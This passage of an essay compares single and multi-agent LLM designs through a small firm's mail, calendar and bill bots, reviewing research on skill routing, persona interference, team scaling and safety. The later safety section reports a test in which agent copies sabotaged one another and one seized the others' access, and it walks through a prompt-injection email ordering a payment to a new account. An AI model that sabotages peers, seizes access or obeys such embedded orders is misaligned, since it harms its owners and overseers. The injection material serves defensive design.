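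Here n is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a small library, κ is the library size at which accuracy falls to half of α, and γ sets how steeply it falls. For GPT-4o-mini, κ was 91.8 and γ was 1.72. The fitted curve declines steadily, from roughly 90% at 20 skills to 72% at 50, 48% at 92 and 20% at 200, although Li calls the result a phase transition. The curve therefore has no sharp drop that a developer could use to set a safe limit.

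Similar descriptions caused much of the drop in accuracy. With 20 clearly different skills, both models chose correctly every time. When Li replaced these with ten pairs of similar skills, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. It is less clear how much harm such errors would cause. Li describes the similar skills as different operations, such as a sum and an average, but her appendix lists "Calculate Sum", "Compute Total" and "Sum Numbers", and an agent that picked the wrong one of those would still get the right answer.

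Longer instructions made no measurable difference, but grouping the skills helped. Choosing a group first and then a skill within it raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy in large libraries from about 45% to 83–85%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%. Li suggests that a multi-agent system with specialised routers may do better than one agent once the library is large.

Both of Li's models date from 2024, and newer ones differ widely in how many skills they can handle. *SkillCoach* (2026) started with only the correct skills and added real but irrelevant ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash began making worse choices after 26 or 27 additions, and another model after about 194. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) finds that the point of decline also depends on the search method, the length of the descriptions and how much the skills overlap.

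Public skill libraries are far larger than any of these, so an agent needs a shortlist before it can choose. In *SkillsVote* (2026), GPT-5.5 searched 79,141 skills and scored 62.7 for its ten best suggestions, while the search software from *SkillRouter* (2026) scored 46.7. *SkillRouter* points out that an agent that receives the wrong shortlist has little chance to recover.

A large library can also lead an agent to use no skill at all. In the experiments in *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026), agents loaded fewer skills as the library grew, and seldom loaded wrong ones instead. Hiding the irrelevant descriptions largely restored skill loading. Li could not have observed this failure, because her prompt required the model to name a skill every time. If the skill descriptions are distinct, the owner of the small firm need not worry about these problems, because the firm's three jobs might amount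 to a dozen skills.

### Interference between personas

Sharing a context can also make an agent worse at its job, since whatever one persona wrote is still there when the next begins. Nakatsu and Wang looked for this effect in *Decoupling Logic from Persona* (2026), using two small models run on a laptop, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. Each model had to give sound advice while speaking as one of two characters from Japanese comics. In one task, an exhausted user plans to drink three energy drinks before a pitch to investors, and the right advice is no caffeine, a 20-minute nap and cold water. In the other, a user asks whether a digital token might cause trouble under American securities law.

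The mixed arrangement used one call, which received everything and wrote both an assessment and a reply in character. The separated arrangement used two calls. The logic call received only the current request and the user's readings, and wrote a short structured assessment. The persona call received the conversation and a summary of what to advise, and wrote the reply. A control arrangement kept the two calls separate but also gave the logic call the conversation.

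Nakatsu and Wang added clutter in stages. They first added eight to ten turns of misleading chat in which the assistant had, for example, tolerated one energy drink, then a long, anxious message from the user, and finally sample replies in the character's voice. They made 480 runs, covering two models, four levels of clutter, three arrangements, two tasks and two characters, with five repetitions of each combination. They scored each assessment by counting keywords, mainly for the actions it recommended. An assessment without the required structure received the minimum score of 0.15.

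| Model and arrangement | No clutter | Most clutter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, mixed | 0.669 | 0.150 |
| Llama, separated | 0.655 | 0.655 |
| Llama, separated, logic call reads the conversation | 0.655 | 0.650 |
| Gemma, mixed | 0.487 | 0.150 |
| Gemma, separated | 0.695 | 0.695 |
| Gemma, separated, logic call reads the conversation | 0.695 | 0.150 |

The separated scores stay constant by design, because the logic call receives the same text and the same random seed whatever happens in the conversation. The mixed scores are therefore better evidence of interference. With Llama and the most clutter, 95% of mixed runs produced no structured assessment, and the model typically chatted in character instead. When Nakatsu and Wang scored all the text regardless of structure, the result still fell from 0.78 to 0.38, so about half the useful content was missing too. Llama's logic call performed fairly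 well with the same conversation once it no longer had to play the character, but Gemma's held up only when the conversation was withheld.

Withholding the conversation also has drawbacks. With only the misleading chat added, Llama's logic call scored 0.798 when it read the chat and 0.655 when it did not, because one earlier reply had recommended a nap and ice water. The firm faces the same trade-off, since a bill bot that never reads the mail cannot be misled by it but also misses the remark about overcharging. Separation was also slower, at 28.2 seconds against 18.2 for an uncluttered turn with Llama.

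Both researchers work for the company whose design they tested. They planned 30 to 50 tasks but used only two, which they wrote themselves. Separation made no difference to Llama's score when the context was free of clutter. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can lose track of its task when the context is full of misleading in-character dialogue, but it is weak evidence about the much larger models that a firm would probably use.

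A persona can also affect performance without any such history. Cao, Sun and Yue (2025), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, gave agents 23 personas based on gender, origin, religion or profession, none relevant to the work. They tested GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B on a card game, simulated household tasks, online shopping, operating-system commands and database queries. They assigned the persona in a short exchange before each task and left this exchange out of the baseline runs.

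The largest changes came in the card game. DeepSeek-V3's score dropped from 71.2 to 45.0 when its persona was from Africa but rose to 77.0 when its persona was white. Qwen3's score fell from 61.7 to 37.9 with the white persona. Scores for system commands and databases usually moved by no more than five points. Cao and colleagues attribute the changes to social stereotypes, and some results fit, such as GPT-4o-mini doing worst at household tasks as a labourer. But the same persona can raise one model's score and lower another's, and the main results have no error bars. The household scores for the origin personas are all even numbers, which suggests there were 50 tasks. If so, a six-point change is three tasks. The baseline also had no opening exchange, so some of the effect may come from adding one, whatever the persona.

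These results don't favour either of the firm's designs, because a separate bill bot told "you are the accountant" gets the same label as a bookkeeper persona. Cao and colleagues gave each agent one persona per run, and Nakatsu and Wang combined a job with a character, so neither experiment put several working roles into one context. The nearest evidence comes from the single agents in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, which kept every earlier role prompt in their context. AFlow's lost up to 3.7 points and OneFlow's lost none, but merging the agents also changed the history they could see. To isolate the effect of old roles, someone would have to run the same agent twice on the same history, deleting the earlier role prompts in one run.

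## What dividing the work among agents gains and costs

A single agent can stand in for several only if it receives the same text as they do. The firm's three bots each receive different text, so splitting the assistant into three can change how well the bills get paid. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that such a split usually doesn't help. They reason that an agent that has read everything should do at least as well as a team whose members pass messages, provided both do the same amount of thinking.

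### What a message can carry

Suppose the owner wants to know whether to dispute the supplier's invoice. Let Y be the right answer and C be the full context a single agent would see, including the remark that this supplier tends to overcharge. With separate bots, the mail bot reads C and writes a message, M, and the bill bot decides based on M. The mail bot writes M using only C, so M is a function of C, perhaps with some randomness in the wording.

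A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, then applies. In words, nobody can increase the information that a text holds about a question by summarising or rewriting the text. In symbols:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

The mutual information I(Y; C) is the number of bits by which reading the context C reduces uncertainty about the answer Y. If the owner starts with even odds on whether to dispute the invoice, the uncertainty is one bit, and if the full context settles the question, I(Y; C) is 1. The message "Invoice for 900 dollars, due Friday" may leave the odds unchanged, making I(Y; M) 0. A better message could carry the whole bit, but no message can carry more information about Y than C does.

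Tran and Kiela derive from this that P(C) ≤ P(M), where P(C) and P(M) are the lowest error rates any reader could achieve from the context C and from the message M. Their proof is that someone who has C can write the message the mail bot would write and then decide as the bill bot would. This procedure makes exactly as many mistakes as the two bots do, and there may be a better one. An ideal reader also does no better with both C and M than with C alone, since M adds no information to C.

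### What the argument assumes

The proof is sound, but it concerns an ideal reader who extracts everything a text implies. It applies to real agents only if the team does no more thinking than the single agent, the single agent makes full use of its context, and the team learns nothing from outside that context.

The assumption about thinking is necessary because the inequality does not account for effort. A long multiplication problem determines its answer, so in the theorem's sense anyone who has read the problem has all the information. A model may still need thousands of tokens to work the answer out. A team that does more work can therefore beat a single agent without contradicting the theorem. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a method for comparing agents and teams fairly, likewise notes that the mathematics does not settle whether a debate beats a set of independent answers that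 use as many tokens, so only experiments can settle it.

A model is unlikely to make full use of a long context. Tran and Kiela cite earlier research in which models overlooked facts in the middle of their input and became less reliable as it grew. They represent this by treating the single agent as if it worked from a degraded context. The theorem doesn't establish whether a degraded context is better or worse than a message written from the full one. A mail bot that picks three relevant lines out of two hundred emails may give the bill bot more usable information than a single agent would find by reading them all. Anthropic relied on the same effect when it had subagents condense web pages for its research feature.

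The last assumption fails when the agents have tools or sources of their own. If the bill bot looks up last year's invoices at the bank, it learns something that wasn't in the mail, and its reply is no longer a function of C. A single agent with the same access could look up the invoices too, and the theorem would apply again if C included them. But that agent would have to do every such lookup itself and hold all the results in its context.

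Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives the general condition that messages can add information only if the agents' private evidence, taken together, bears on the answer beyond what they all already share. The evidence has to be considered together because pieces that are uninformative separately can settle a question when combined. Suppose three agents each know the result of one fair coin toss, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Any two results leave the probability at 50%, but all three give the answer.

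Giving agents private evidence doesn't guarantee that the team will use it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a test of this kind, in which each agent saw only part of the evidence and chose among four options. Debating agents did better than a pool of independent answers that used less compute, but worse than both random guessing and a control group whose messages had mismatched content.

### Comparisons at equal budgets

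Tran and Kiela tested their argument on FRAMES and MuSiQue, two collections of questions that take several steps to answer. From MuSiQue they kept only questions that require four linked facts. The models were Qwen3-30B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and a 70-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. The budget counted only thinking tokens, which a model writes while working towards an answer, and not prompts or final answers.

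The single agent received the whole budget for one call, while five kinds of team divided it. In the sequential team, which most resembles a single agent, a planner split the question into steps, each worker passed its result to the next, and a final agent wrote the answer. In the debate team, two agents answered separately and criticised each other, then another agent decided the answer. A third kind of team gave its members roles, such as fact extractor and skeptic. In the fourth, agents worked on subtasks in parallel, and in the fifth, they answered independently and a judge chose among their answers. The table shows average percentage accuracy over both collections and all four models.

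| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Team with roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 36.3 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 39.8 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.3 | 42.0 |

At 100 tokens, the single agent did seven to eight points worse than these teams. Tran and Kiela set those results aside because models produce no useful reasoning on so few tokens. The budgets may also have been unequal. About 70% of the sequential team's lead comes from the two Gemini models on FRAMES, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.4% as a team and 36.8% alone. Google's interface controls thinking only approximately, and a team makes several calls, so a team can use more thinking tokens under the same nominal limit. In the 1,000-token runs on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash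 used roughly 220 to 290 thinking tokens per question as a single agent and 480 to 570 as a team.

That discrepancy favours the teams, so their failure to pull ahead at larger budgets is more telling. The single agent led the sequential team by about four points from 1,000 tokens upward, but its lead over the debate shrank from three points to less than one. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, the debate won at every budget, for example by 47.0% to 41.9% at 5,000 tokens. Tran and Kiela treat two systems as tied if their 95% confidence intervals overlap, which is a lenient test for a tie. Their results support the claim in the title less well than the claim that a team adds little on such questions.

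The two designs also failed differently. Of the 1,175 MuSiQue questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered with 1,000 tokens, the single agent alone got 124 right, and the sequential team alone got 72 right. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other candidates, and sometimes found an answer that the single agent never reached. More often the team drifted from the question. In 23 of the 124 cases, the correct answer appeared in the team's thinking but not in its final reply. The single agent made the same mistake in 9 of the 72 cases that only the team got right.

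Tran and Kiela tested what happens when a single agent cannot use its context well by damaging the text before Qwen3-30B read it. They deleted tokens, masked them, replaced them with random ones, or added irrelevant sentences on similar topics. The single agent stayed ahead when the damage was slight, but the sequential team did better when 70% of the tokens were masked or replaced. Adding irrelevant sentences, the kind of damage most like a cluttered mailbox, never put the team ahead. Both systems received the damaged text, so when the team won with masked or replaced tokens, it had no extra information and must have processed the same text better. The theorem allows this when the reader is less than ideal.

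A test with actions instead of questions gave a similar result. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compares one agent with a three-part team on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, after an automatic search had improved both sets of prompts. With equal numbers of model calls, the team completed two more of the 134 tasks than the single agent (1.5 percentage points). With two to three times as much computation, the team only tied with the single agent.

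Many published gains for teams come from comparing the team with one answer from one agent. A team of five that talks for two rounds makes about ten calls, so it is fairer to let the single model answer several times too and take a vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this check to figures from Choi and colleagues. One answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote over five separate answers 74.7%. The vote also took fewer calls than the debate, because its five answers were the debate's opening round. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit covered nine studies, with 123 paired comparisons in which a team had beaten a single answer. In 53 of those comparisons, the team's lead vanished or reversed when the single model was allowed repeated answers.

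Even a vote over five answers is a weak opponent for five debaters, since they also have to read one another. *PACE* includes a formula for the number of independent answers that use as many tokens as a debate:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here K is the number of agents, T the number of rounds, and r the share of an ordinary call's tokens that the model writes instead of reads. With five agents, two rounds and answers as long as the prompts, r is 0.5 and k is 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20. The debate would have to beat a vote over 20 answers to justify the tokens it uses. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, a debate scored 1.5 points below a vote that used as many tokens.

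### Teams that search

All agents in these question-answering tests started from the same text. When agents search software for security flaws, there is more code than one agent can read, and each can find something the others don't know. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents received the same instruction to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each had its own virtual machine, and they coordinated and reviewed one another's findings on a shared forum. A separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents and told each one which section of the code to search.

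With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million. However, the independent agents had to search the core directories, and roughly half of the coordinating agents' findings lay outside them. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token when only flaws in the core directories are counted. On that basis, the rounded figures are about five flaws per million tokens for the coordinating agents and three for the independent ones, even though the coordinating agents' token total includes their work outside those directories.

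Unlike the independent agents, the coordinating agents could talk to each other and choose where to search, so the experiment doesn't show how much the talking alone contributed. Another run, with 45 agents that could search anywhere but had no forum, would show this. Those agents might crowd into the same few files, since copies of one model tend to make the same choices. In the swarm, agents built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which suggests that the forum helped. But the swarm missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, so someone who wants to find as many flaws as possible has a reason to run both methods. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the method, since a coordinating swarm on Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

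In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 100 agents working alone with the same number split into ten teams of ten. They used 12 long tasks with an automatic scorer, such as speeding up a program for graphics chips or completing a formal mathematical proof. On four of the tasks, they also tested one team of 100. Each agent ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, for 12 hours in its own sandbox. Team members had separate contexts and a shared forum, with no roles and no manager. On each task, the researchers kept only the best result from each arrangement.

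The ten teams beat the 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and beat the single large team on all four tasks, by 8% to 30%. The largest gain came on the proof, where the best lone agent scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8.

Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple model of what happens when someone keeps the best of several attempts:

expected best ≈ μ + σ × a(N)

Here μ is the average score of one attempt, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and a(N) is the number of standard deviations by which the best of N attempts typically exceeds the average. For normally distributed scores, a(N) is 0 for one attempt, about 1.5 for ten and about 2.5 for 100. On a task of classifying the points of a network, a lone agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula gives about 52.1 + 2.5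 × 11.8 = 82 for the best of 100 lone agents and 79.0 + 1.5 × 8.5 = 92 for the best of ten teams. A team of 100 is a single attempt, so its expected score is just its average. The formula correctly predicted whether teams or lone agents would win on 9 of the 12 tasks.

One comparison tests the claim that a team's advantage is only extra computation. On the network task, one team of ten averaged 79.0, while the best of ten lone agents, working for the same time, averaged 69.1. Eight of the 12 tasks showed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues conclude that the difference must come from what the agents shared. This doesn't contradict Tran and Kiela, because every run of the scorer gives one agent a fact that the others lack. In most forum posts, an agent reported what it had tried and the score it got. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten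 minutes. Wang and colleagues think such copying helps a small team but leads a large one to settle on a single approach too early.

Letting a lone agent work longer helped much less than adding a second agent. On the same task, the average score rose from 52.0 after 6 hours to 52.7 after 12, while two agents working together for 6 hours scored 5.4 points higher than one. When an orchestrator assigned the work and the other nine agents could not communicate directly with one another, the teams did worse than lone agents on all three tasks tested. Workers had to wait for the orchestrator, and discoveries spread only through it.

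Some of these figures are uncertain because they come from few runs. Wang and colleagues had only 10 or 11 team runs per task, so the best-of-ten result comes from practically one set of ten teams. They ran each larger team only one to five times, and the forum index in teams of 64 and 100 agents listed only new and unread posts, which could have held those teams back. They counted agents and hours rather than tokens. Picking the best of ten teams also depends on the automatic scorer, since without one somebody would have to judge which team had done best.

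According to Understanding AI, researchers at Microsoft and Berkeley reached a compatible result in a paper of 17 September 2026. Teams of agents scored higher than individual agents on certain benchmarks, even when the individuals had plenty of time and resources, and only a team completed one of the tasks. Teams helped most on long tasks in which agents could check their progress along the way. The description fits *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* by Park and colleagues, in which, as Wang and colleagues summarise it, up to five identical agents share verified progress in a common log.

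### More agents or more time

A larger team may finish sooner without achieving more in the end. Understanding AI reports this pattern from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests. Moving from one agent to ten brought the largest improvement, and further agents added much less. With two hours to work, 100 agents far outperformed 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when given more time.

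Economists describe this kind of loss in human teams with a "stepping on toes" parameter, λ. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, has applied it to swarms. If N agents work on a task together, they finish it N^λ times as fast as one agent would. Ten agents finish ten times as fast when λ is 1, because the work divides perfectly, and no faster than one agent when λ is 0. Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, close to economists' estimates for people.

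With those values, ten agents work 10^0.5 to 10^0.7 times as fast as one, or about 3.2 to 5 times. They would finish a job that takes one agent ten hours in about two to three hours, but they would use 20 to 32 agent-hours, which is 2 to 3.2 times as many as the single agent. A hundred agents would be 10 to 25 times as fast as one and use 4 to 10 times as many agent-hours.

A single λ is only an average over tasks and team sizes. Agents can split the sorting of a thousand unrelated emails almost perfectly, but they can hardly split a calculation in which each step depends on the one before. The Opus 5.5 results also suggest that returns fall more steeply as a team grows, which a constant λ would not reflect.

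In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam accepts that parallel agents save time but finds much weaker gains on problems that a single agent cannot solve. He thinks each tenfold increase in agents may add the same small improvement, or less each time. The dispute matters most for forecasts of AI research. Naam cites a 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues that assumes doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. This implies an exponent of roughly 1.4, at least twice Ord's estimate for swarms. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but a forecast that treats extra agents as extra researchers needs some reason to expect them to be so much more productive than Ord's estimate suggests. Noam Brown of OpenAI doesn't expect swarms to speed up AI research a hundredfold any time soon, though he has not ruled out a threefold acceleration.

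The most prominent case is OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a million-dollar prize. *OpenAI aurait résolu un problème mathématique vieux de 90 ans*, an article by Laurence on the French site Mac4Ever, reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, exchanged nearly 3 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. Each agent therefore averaged about 300 messages and 13 million tokens. At OpenAI's list prices for its most advanced models, the work would cost close to 10 million dollars. Independent mathematicians had not yet verified the proof when Laurence wrote.

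Brown says he has no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents, and he thinks 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI doesn't know, because it never ran the smaller experiment, which would also have been very expensive. He gives most of the credit to the new, unreleased model the agents ran on. If Ord's λ applied to that model and to a swarm that large, which nobody has shown, 1,000 agents would have needed 12 to 18 days instead of less than four.

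Other work on the problem gives Brown's view some support. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced the night before OpenAI's announcement that he and Levent Alpöge had solved three closely related problems. Buckmaster stressed that a mathematician and a language model could now do such work in a month. Their results did not fully solve the problem, so they don't show that a small team would have done so, but they make it hard to credit most of the progress to the size of the swarm.

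OpenAI also had a reason to hurry. It started after hearing rumours of a rival effort, so finishing in four days may have been worth wasting a lot of computation. Speed has no such benefit for an owner whose bills are due at the end of the month.

### Which jobs to divide

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) investigates which tasks suit teams of agents. Wang and colleagues summarise the result as a range from large gains to large losses, depending on the task. In Tran and Kiela's summary, when computation is equal, the gains are concentrated in weaker models and harder tasks, and they shrink or reverse as the underlying model improves. *PACE* adds that on tasks involving tools, when teams and single agents had the same limit on steps, the gains levelled off once a single agent succeeded about 45% of the time.

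Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses a simple model to explain why discussion would stop helping. Suppose that in every round, 20% of the agents with a wrong answer switch to the right one, and 10% of those with the right answer switch to a wrong one. Accuracy then moves towards 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1), or 67%, so discussion improves a group that starts at 50% and worsens one that starts at 80%. The model is crude because it assumes that an agent is equally likely to switch however many of the others disagree, but developers can measure the two switching rates before they add another round.

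Difficulty alone, however, is a poor guide to how much teams gain, because the evidence is inconsistent. Wang and colleagues found the largest gains on tasks where lone agents rarely succeeded. When they switched to the stronger DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams gained less on the tasks that were easy for that model. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, with the largest gains on easy programming tasks. Its teams had four to five workers and used at least 44 tool calls, compared with 19 to 22 for a single agent, so part of the gain may come from extra work. Easy programs may also be easier to divide into parts.

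Dividing work among agents seems to help more when partial results can be checked. In the successful teams in these experiments, agents could test a flaw or score a solution, and others could then build on the result. In Tran and Kiela's sequential team, each worker had only the previous worker's text, so a mistake could pass from one worker to the next. Programming falls in between, because tests can check each piece but the pieces still have to fit together. *AutoSwarm* (2026), a system that assigns responsibilities to agents and has them review shared work, raised the pass rate on long command-line tasks by 10 to 15 percentage points with three models. With one of them, MiniMax-M3, the agents completed many more new features but also modified protected files more often, and slightly fewer existing functions kept working.

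The firm would gain little from dividing its three jobs this way. One agent can read a day's mail without filling its context, there is no score for the decision to dispute an invoice, and separate bots could fail to pass on the remark about overcharging. If the firm had to compare the prices of 300 suppliers, several agents could each take a share and return figures that the owner can check against the invoices. For the ordinary mail and bills, the owner would need a reason other than better or faster work to use separate bots, such as keeping the agent that reads strangers' emails from being able to spend money.

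## Whether separate bots are safer: limited permissions and independent checks

An owner who gives email and bills to separate bots for safety hopes for two benefits. The bot that reads strangers' emails cannot spend money, and a bot that took no part in a decision can check it. Firms have long divided work among people in the same way. The clerk who enters invoices does not sign the cheques, and an auditor later checks the books. But the clerk and the auditor are different people, while the firm's bots may all be one model with different instructions, so separating them does not provide all of the same protection.

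### Giving each bot only what its job needs

Least privilege is the rule that each part of a system gets only the permissions its own job needs. It limits the damage when a part goes wrong, whether through a bug or an attack, and it doesn't assume that any part is hostile. One way to apply it to the firm is to suppose that an outsider fully controls what one agent writes, and to work out the worst that could follow.

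| Agent | What it can use | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with three personas | Mailbox, calendar and bank account | An empty bank account |
| Mail bot | Mailbox, messages to the other bots | Missing mail and false information for the other bots |
| Calendar bot | Calendar | Wrong or deleted appointments |
| Bill bot | Payments up to the bank's limit | Wrong payments up to that limit |

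The bill bot is still dangerous in this table, but an outsider can't reach it directly because it never opens the mailbox. In OpenAI's guide, this kind of isolation is a valid reason to add a specialist.

Dividing authority too finely adds coordination work, because a bot must ask another bot to do anything it lacks permission for. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports an extreme case from an informal test by researchers at Y Combinator and Olam Labs, who gave 50 agents three hours to build a civilisation in the game. Four of the agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat. A firm with three jobs is unlikely to see anything this extreme, but an owner who split payments among five bots might see a milder version.

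### How an email can give orders

A model receives the developer's instructions, the owner's request and a supplier's email as a single sequence of tokens, so it can't tell them apart by the route they arrived by, as an employee usually can. The program can label each part, but the labels are only more tokens. Developers train models to give the developer's instructions priority over orders that appear in a document, and this works much of the time, but nothing in the program guarantees it. In a prompt injection, someone exploits this by putting text where an agent will read it, to get the model to follow the text as an instruction.

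Suppose an attacker sends an email containing an invoice and an instruction for any assistant that reads it to pay at once into a new account. The firm's multi-persona agent reads the email as the mail reader, but the payment function is still on its list of tools. If the model follows the attacker's instruction, it requests the payment and the program makes it. The model's context also contains the developer's instruction to leave payments to the bookkeeper, but it is uncertain which instruction the model will follow.

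With three bots, only the mail bot reads the email. It may be just as easy to fool, but it has no payment function, so the attacker has to get the order to the bill bot through the mail bot's message. This may not be difficult if the mail bot writes ordinary prose. Even an accurate summary could read "The supplier wants 900 dollars today, paid into its new account." The bill bot gets that sentence from another of the firm's bots, without the email that would show where it came from, so the order may look more legitimate than it did in the original. The bill bot would then make the payment with permissions it properly holds. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses its real authority on behalf of someone who has none.

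Splitting the jobs therefore protects the bank account only if something outside the models enforces the permissions and the mail bot's message cannot carry a hidden instruction. The owner could have a program accept only a form with four entries from the mail bot: a supplier from the firm's list, an invoice number, an amount and a due date. The program would look up the supplier's account number in the firm's own records. An attacker who controlled the mail bot could still inflate an amount or invent an invoice, but the payment would go to a supplier on the list and could not exceed the limit.

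The form blocks the owner's useful remarks along with an attacker's words, so it also keeps out the remark that this supplier tends to overcharge. The owner can recover only what fits into a field. Here a single checkbox may be enough, because the mail bot only has to report whether to dispute the invoice. A compromised mail bot could leave the box empty, and the firm would then overpay a real supplier, but an attacker couldn't use the checkbox to send a new account number. Jobs whose results don't fit easily into fields, such as passing on a customer's complaint, are much harder to protect this way.

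This arrangement is easy to undo by accident. If the bill bot opens the attached invoice to confirm the amount, it reads a document that an outsider wrote, and the attacker no longer needs the mail bot. Outsiders can reach the calendar bot in the same way, through the text of meeting invitations. The owner needs to keep outsiders' text away from any bot that can pay, and having one bot per job does this only if no job involves both reading such text and paying.

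The program could also stop the attack with a single agent by removing the payment function as soon as any outside mail entered the context. The agent could then pay nothing until the program started a fresh context without the mail, and that context would in effect be a second agent under the same name. So the owner doesn't need several named bots, but one context still cannot safely read strangers' mail and hold the bank login.

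A good enough model in the bill bot might also notice when the mail bot's messages are false. Anthropic tested something similar in August 2026. A listening agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not observe. It relied on four scripted scouts that each reported part of the facts, and one of them lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered. Nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable. As the lying rate rose, accuracy on the route decisions fell to 62% with Anthropic's Sonnet models but stayed near 85% with the stronger Mythos 5.

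Better models clearly help, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. A bill bot that receives information only from the mail bot has nothing to check it against. Access to the firm's own order records would probably protect the bill bot more than a newer model would.

### Limits outside the model

Developers learned early not to rely on instructions alone. For instance, Li and colleagues had the program enforce their ban on swapping roles. For agents with logins and money, the equivalent is a check that runs after the model requests an action and before the action is carried out.

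*OpenBot* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for the PyTorch software library, explains why separate bots often lack such a check. Most agent frameworks run a tool as soon as the model requests it. Developers who connect several agents to one browser also let them share login sessions and a download folder. In the firm, the mail bot could be logged in at the bank because the bill bot had used the same browser an hour earlier, even though the owner never gave the mail bot the password.

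CopilotKit's platform, which the post introduces, gives each bot a container, a sealed-off part of the computer with its own browser and working folder. Bots cannot see one another's logins or files. Any call that touches the browser, a file or an outside tool must pass through one gateway, which checks the call against a policy and records it in an audit log before running it. If the gateway blocks a call, it records the rule it applied. A security officer can therefore look up what an agent clicked instead of guessing from the conversation. The project is still at an early stage.

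Ordinary operating systems can already enforce some of these limits. Inference Cooperative's *Agentic systems* describes how a cooperative that offers its members access to AI models runs four agents of its own. Each has a separate Unix account, a separate key, its own identity on the chat server, one job, one chat room and a limit on what it can access. Only a person holds root, the account with power over the whole machine. If an agent's account lacks permission to read a file, the operating system blocks the attempt, whatever the model has written. The cooperative also has a rule that content is "data, never instructions". This is the right rule against prompt injection, but a developer can't guarantee that a model will follow it. The account's limits still apply if it doesn't.

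Neither a gateway nor an account can check whether a permitted action is sensible. A policy that lets the bill bot pay listed suppliers up to 1,000 dollars will also let it pay one of them for an inflated 900-dollar invoice. If bots share a gateway, one mistake in its policy can affect them all at once.

Separate agents without separate permissions can harm one another considerably. In another of Anthropic's tests, three copies of one model were each told to convert the same program, on a shared machine, into a different programming language. Each copy had its own context and its own computer, and at first none knew about the others, but all had administrator rights on the shared machine. They soon began to sabotage one another's work, and in many runs one agent ended the conflict by taking away the others' access. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older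 Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. An owner who depends on the model's restraint would have to test it again after every upgrade. An agent without administrator rights normally can't lock the others out, whichever model it runs on.

### What a second reviewer adds

Limits on the bill bot won't stop it from overpaying a known supplier by a modest amount. To catch such errors, the owner might add a second bot that checks every invoice before the payment goes out. The second bot will help less if it tends to miss the same errors as the bill bot.

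Suppose each bot misses 10% of the invoices that the firm should dispute. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. To allow for misses that coincide, let A be 1 when the bill bot misses an error and 0 when it catches it, and let B be the same for the checking bot. The probability that both miss is the average value of A × B, which equals the product of the two averages plus the covariance of A and B. Each average is p, the miss rate. The variance of a quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 is p(1 − p), and the covariance is that variance multiplied by the correlation ρ. This gives:

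P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. The checking bot then catches a little under half of the errors that the bill bot lets through, although the owner may have expected it to catch nine out of ten.

| Correlation | Both bots miss | Of 100 errors the bill bot misses, the checker also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19 |
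| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 91 |
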